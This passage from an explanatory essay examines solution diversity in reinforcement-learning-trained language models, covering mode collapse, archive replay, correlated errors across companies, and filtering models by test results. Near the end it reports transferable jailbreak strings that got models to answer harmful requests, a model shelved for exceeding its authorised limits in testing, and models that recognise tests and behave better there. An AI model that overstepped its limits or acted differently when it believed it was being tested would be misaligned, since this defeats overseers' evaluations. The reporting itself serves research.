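where p_i is how often the model chooses the option, r_i is its reward and R is the average reward. Here R is 0.4, so the river path gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the hill path gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both paths work equally well, but the river path's lead grows because the model tries it more often. If the hill path falls to 1% of attempts, about 85% of batches of 16 attempts won't include it at all, and training then has no success on the hill path to reinforce.

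d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe this feedback loop and measure its effects. They wrote problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ,

1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If a model divides its correct answers equally between two solutions, the result is 0.5. If it gives one of them 95% of the time, the result is 0.095.

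Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small public model, with three versions of reinforcement learning on five kinds of problem reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of programming problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

Leading models' solutions varied very little to begin with. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at a set of colouring problems, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, about 500 attempts found between one and four. A developer who tries to build a diverse set of solutions by asking one model many times will therefore mostly get duplicates.

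However, these solutions are answers to a problem, not policies that will later be used in changed conditions. Two colourings of the same network may be equally good in every respect that matters, in which case losing one would do no harm.

### Replaying an archive of different solutions

One remedy is to store different correct solutions and keep training the model on them. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, use quality-diversity search to fill the store. They tested the method in October 2026 on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a public model with four billion parameters, and on the task of turning a question into a database query. It works like this:

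1. Ask the original model for solutions to a set of training questions, and keep the correct ones.
2. Have another language model list the general approaches. Sort the solutions into cells by approach and by structural features, such as whether a query joins two tables or nests one query inside another.
3. Ask the original model to rewrite a stored solution using an approach that the archive lacks. If the result is correct, put it in its cell. If the cell is occupied, keep the shorter of the two.
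4. Train the model with reinforcement learning, and at every step also train it to reproduce some of the archived solutions.

The combined loss is

0.95 · L_RL + 0.05 · L_replay,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_replay is the average of −ln p over the words and symbols of the archived solutions, and p is the probability the model gives to each one. If the model still gives them a probability of 0.9, the replay loss is about 0.11. If it has nearly forgotten a solution and gives them 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so training pushes much harder to restore it.

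Moussa and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions from the BIRD collection and built the archive from 1,000 of them. They compared EliteReplay with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with three methods meant to preserve variety or raise the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. MaxRL emphasises hard questions, DPH-F keeps the model close to its original behaviour on questions it already solves, and SetPO rewards varied answers. For the out-of-distribution test they used Spider, a collection whose databases were not in the training data.

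| Measure | BIRD: best rival | BIRD: EliteReplay | Spider: best rival | Spider: EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 128 attempts correct | 73.7% | 74.8% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| Original model's correct strategies retained | 39% | 62% | 37% | 60% |

The first row measures coverage over a candidate set of 128 attempts. On BIRD, the original model covered 73.6% of questions. GRPO, DPH-F and SetPO lowered this to 68–69%, though they more than doubled the share of first attempts that were correct. EliteReplay avoided the loss. On Spider, it also got 78.6% of first attempts right, compared with at most 76.2% for the others, and its correct answers used an average of 9.4 different strategies per question, compared with 5.3 for the next-best method.

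Variety also helped when a question had two meanings. "Employees of a department", for example, can mean the people who work there now or everyone who ever has. With 128 attempts, EliteReplay produced correct queries for both meanings on 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method. The original model did so on 37.0%, so even EliteReplay lost some of the original's ability to cover both meanings.

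It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the archive's diversity and how much from replaying correct solutions of any kind. When Moussa and colleagues replaced the archive with ordinary samples from the original model, coverage on BIRD was 75.6%, slightly higher than with the diverse archive, though the answers used fewer strategies (7.4 instead of 9.1). A comparison without reinforcement learning gives better evidence for diversity. A model trained only to imitate the diverse archive covered 92.8% of Spider questions, and the gain over imitating ordinary samples was eight to nine percentage points. But imitation alone made the model unreliable, with at most 37% of first attempts correct on BIRD.

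The replay also has to continue during reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the model on the archive first and then used RL alone, coverage on BIRD fell to 68.5%, about the same as with GRPO.

Spider is a fairly mild change, since the task is still to write database queries. On mathematics problems, a more distant test, three of the four rival methods made the model worse on its first attempt, while EliteReplay raised accuracy from 28.3% to 35.5%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that rehearsing old solutions prevents forgetting, which would be a benefit of replay more than of variety. Their experiments cover only one model and do not test carry-over. The right query is often among the 128 attempts, but a user who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which attempt is right.

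d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a similar method raised both accuracy and variety for three small models. Their method stores one example of each correct solution the model discovers during training, and replays all of them equally often. A solution the model found once then gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times, which interrupts the feedback loop.

### Diverse problems for a single model

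A developer can also put the variety into the training problems. This produces one model instead of a set of candidates, so it is a form of anticipate-and-train. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had one language model write new mathematics problems by altering existing ones, then trained another, Gemma-2-9B, on a selection of them. They labelled each problem with the skills it requires, such as algebra or the pigeonhole principle. They measured quality by difficulty, and discarded problems that the model being trained almost never or almost always solved.

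They selected training sets of equal size from the same large pool for diversity, for quality, for both, or at random. Selecting for quality alone worked better than selecting for diversity alone on new problems like the original ones, but worse on AIME, a harder American competition. With 96 attempts per AIME problem, the model trained on the diverse set solved 25% and the one trained on the random set solved 19%. This advantage was not clear with fewer than about 16 attempts, so diversity seems to have improved the model's coverage more than its typical answer. Selecting for both worked best overall.

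A separate experiment in the same paper, which compared ways of writing the problems instead of ways of selecting them, had the opposite result. The method that altered randomly chosen original problems produced the least diverse data, yet the models trained on it did best on both the familiar problems and AIME. Havrilla and colleagues offer two explanations. The more elaborate methods produced fewer usable problems, and those that built on the hardest problems so far often built on flawed ones, because a problem with a wrong answer looks very difficult. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on reliably discarding bad data first.

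Training a model on several solutions to each problem can also help. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on 300 problems with one solution each and another on 100 problems with three different solutions each. The two models did about equally well on their first attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on three solutions per problem solved 2.8 percentage points more of the test problems on average. The test problems were of the same general kind as the training problems, so this is evidence about coverage on ordinary tasks.

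### When forcing solutions apart does harm

EliteReplay stores a different solution only if it is correct. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) shows what can happen when training rewards difference without requiring correctness. Dillon, an independent researcher, worked with a network that solves very hard Sudoku puzzles by improving its answer over many steps. The network has seven million parameters and does not process language, so it is far simpler than the other models discussed here.

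He gave the network differently presented versions of the same puzzle and added a penalty when it solved them in similar ways. The solution paths moved apart, but only because the network found worse solutions to both versions, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 48.2%. This is perhaps unsurprising, since two versions of one puzzle have the same logical structure and a good method should treat them alike.

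Other attempts produced no variety. Three output layers on a shared network gave identical answers within 1,000 training steps, despite a reward for being different. Three hypotheses with no shared weights also reached the same solution.

The successful method started the network's reasoning from four different internal states and trained only the one that came closest to the right answer. This raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.9%, even though the finished network needs just one starting state. Running the other three states took extra computing time, but the method didn't force them to give wrong answers just to make them different.

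Dillon also found that the ordinary network could solve 89% of the puzzles it had failed once he swapped digits, for example by exchanging every 3 and 7. Given eight such versions of each puzzle, it solved at least one about 99% of the time, so the main problem was choosing the right attempt. Taking the answer from whichever of 12 runs finished first gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for averaging all of them, because the network tends to finish quickly when it is right. Choosing this way takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the answer. But all the puzzles were of one kind, and in an unfamiliar situation a model may finish quickly even when it is wrong.

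### Are different companies' models independent bets?

A developer or a government might seek diversity without special training by using models from several companies. Suppose five models each fail in 10% of unusual situations. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 of these situations. If a shared flaw makes them all fail in the same 5% of situations, they fail together at least 5,000 times as often.

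*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

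Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they instead agree on 90% of questions, the similarity measure κ is about 0.46, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical answers. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models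 became more capable, and that a language model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This bias is a problem when one model is used to cull others.

Some of this similarity may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. Both studies also used mostly ordinary questions, but a developer who is relying on models to fail independently needs to know whether they do so in unusual situations.

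In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for jailbreaks, strings of text that would make small public models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models they had no access to during the search. The strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Different companies' models therefore shared a weakness that nobody had deliberately built into them, though to different degrees.

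Later work found more similarity on open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models often give very similar responses even to requests with countless good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. But d'Aliberti and colleagues found that separately trained models tend to settle on different correct solutions to the same problem, so mixing two models' answers covers more solutions than either model does alone.

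These findings are compatible, because two models can prefer different correct colourings of a network and still be confused by the same misleading question. The findings suggest that using models from several companies is better than using copies of one, but that a developer should count them as far fewer independent models than there are companies. The models learn from much of the same text, with similar designs and training methods, and companies can copy one another's successes within months.

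### A filter with one candidate

Companies sometimes discard a model, or at least hold it back, because of its test results. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

This was the kind of filter Lehman and colleagues describe, but OpenAI applied it to one candidate instead of a diverse set. Filtering one candidate can prevent a bad release, but it can't find a better model. In the earlier example, where 27% of candidates pass an outlier test, a developer with 20 candidates would have about five left. If a developer has only one, there is a 73% chance that it fails, and the developer then has to keep using an older model, train a new one or repair the one that failed.

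Repairing a model is the most tempting choice when it was expensive to train, but adjusting it until it passes the same tests is not culling. OpenAI tested for a danger it already knew about, so rejecting the model was sensible whether or not the results predict anything about unforeseen situations.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading language models can often tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass a filter that should have rejected it.
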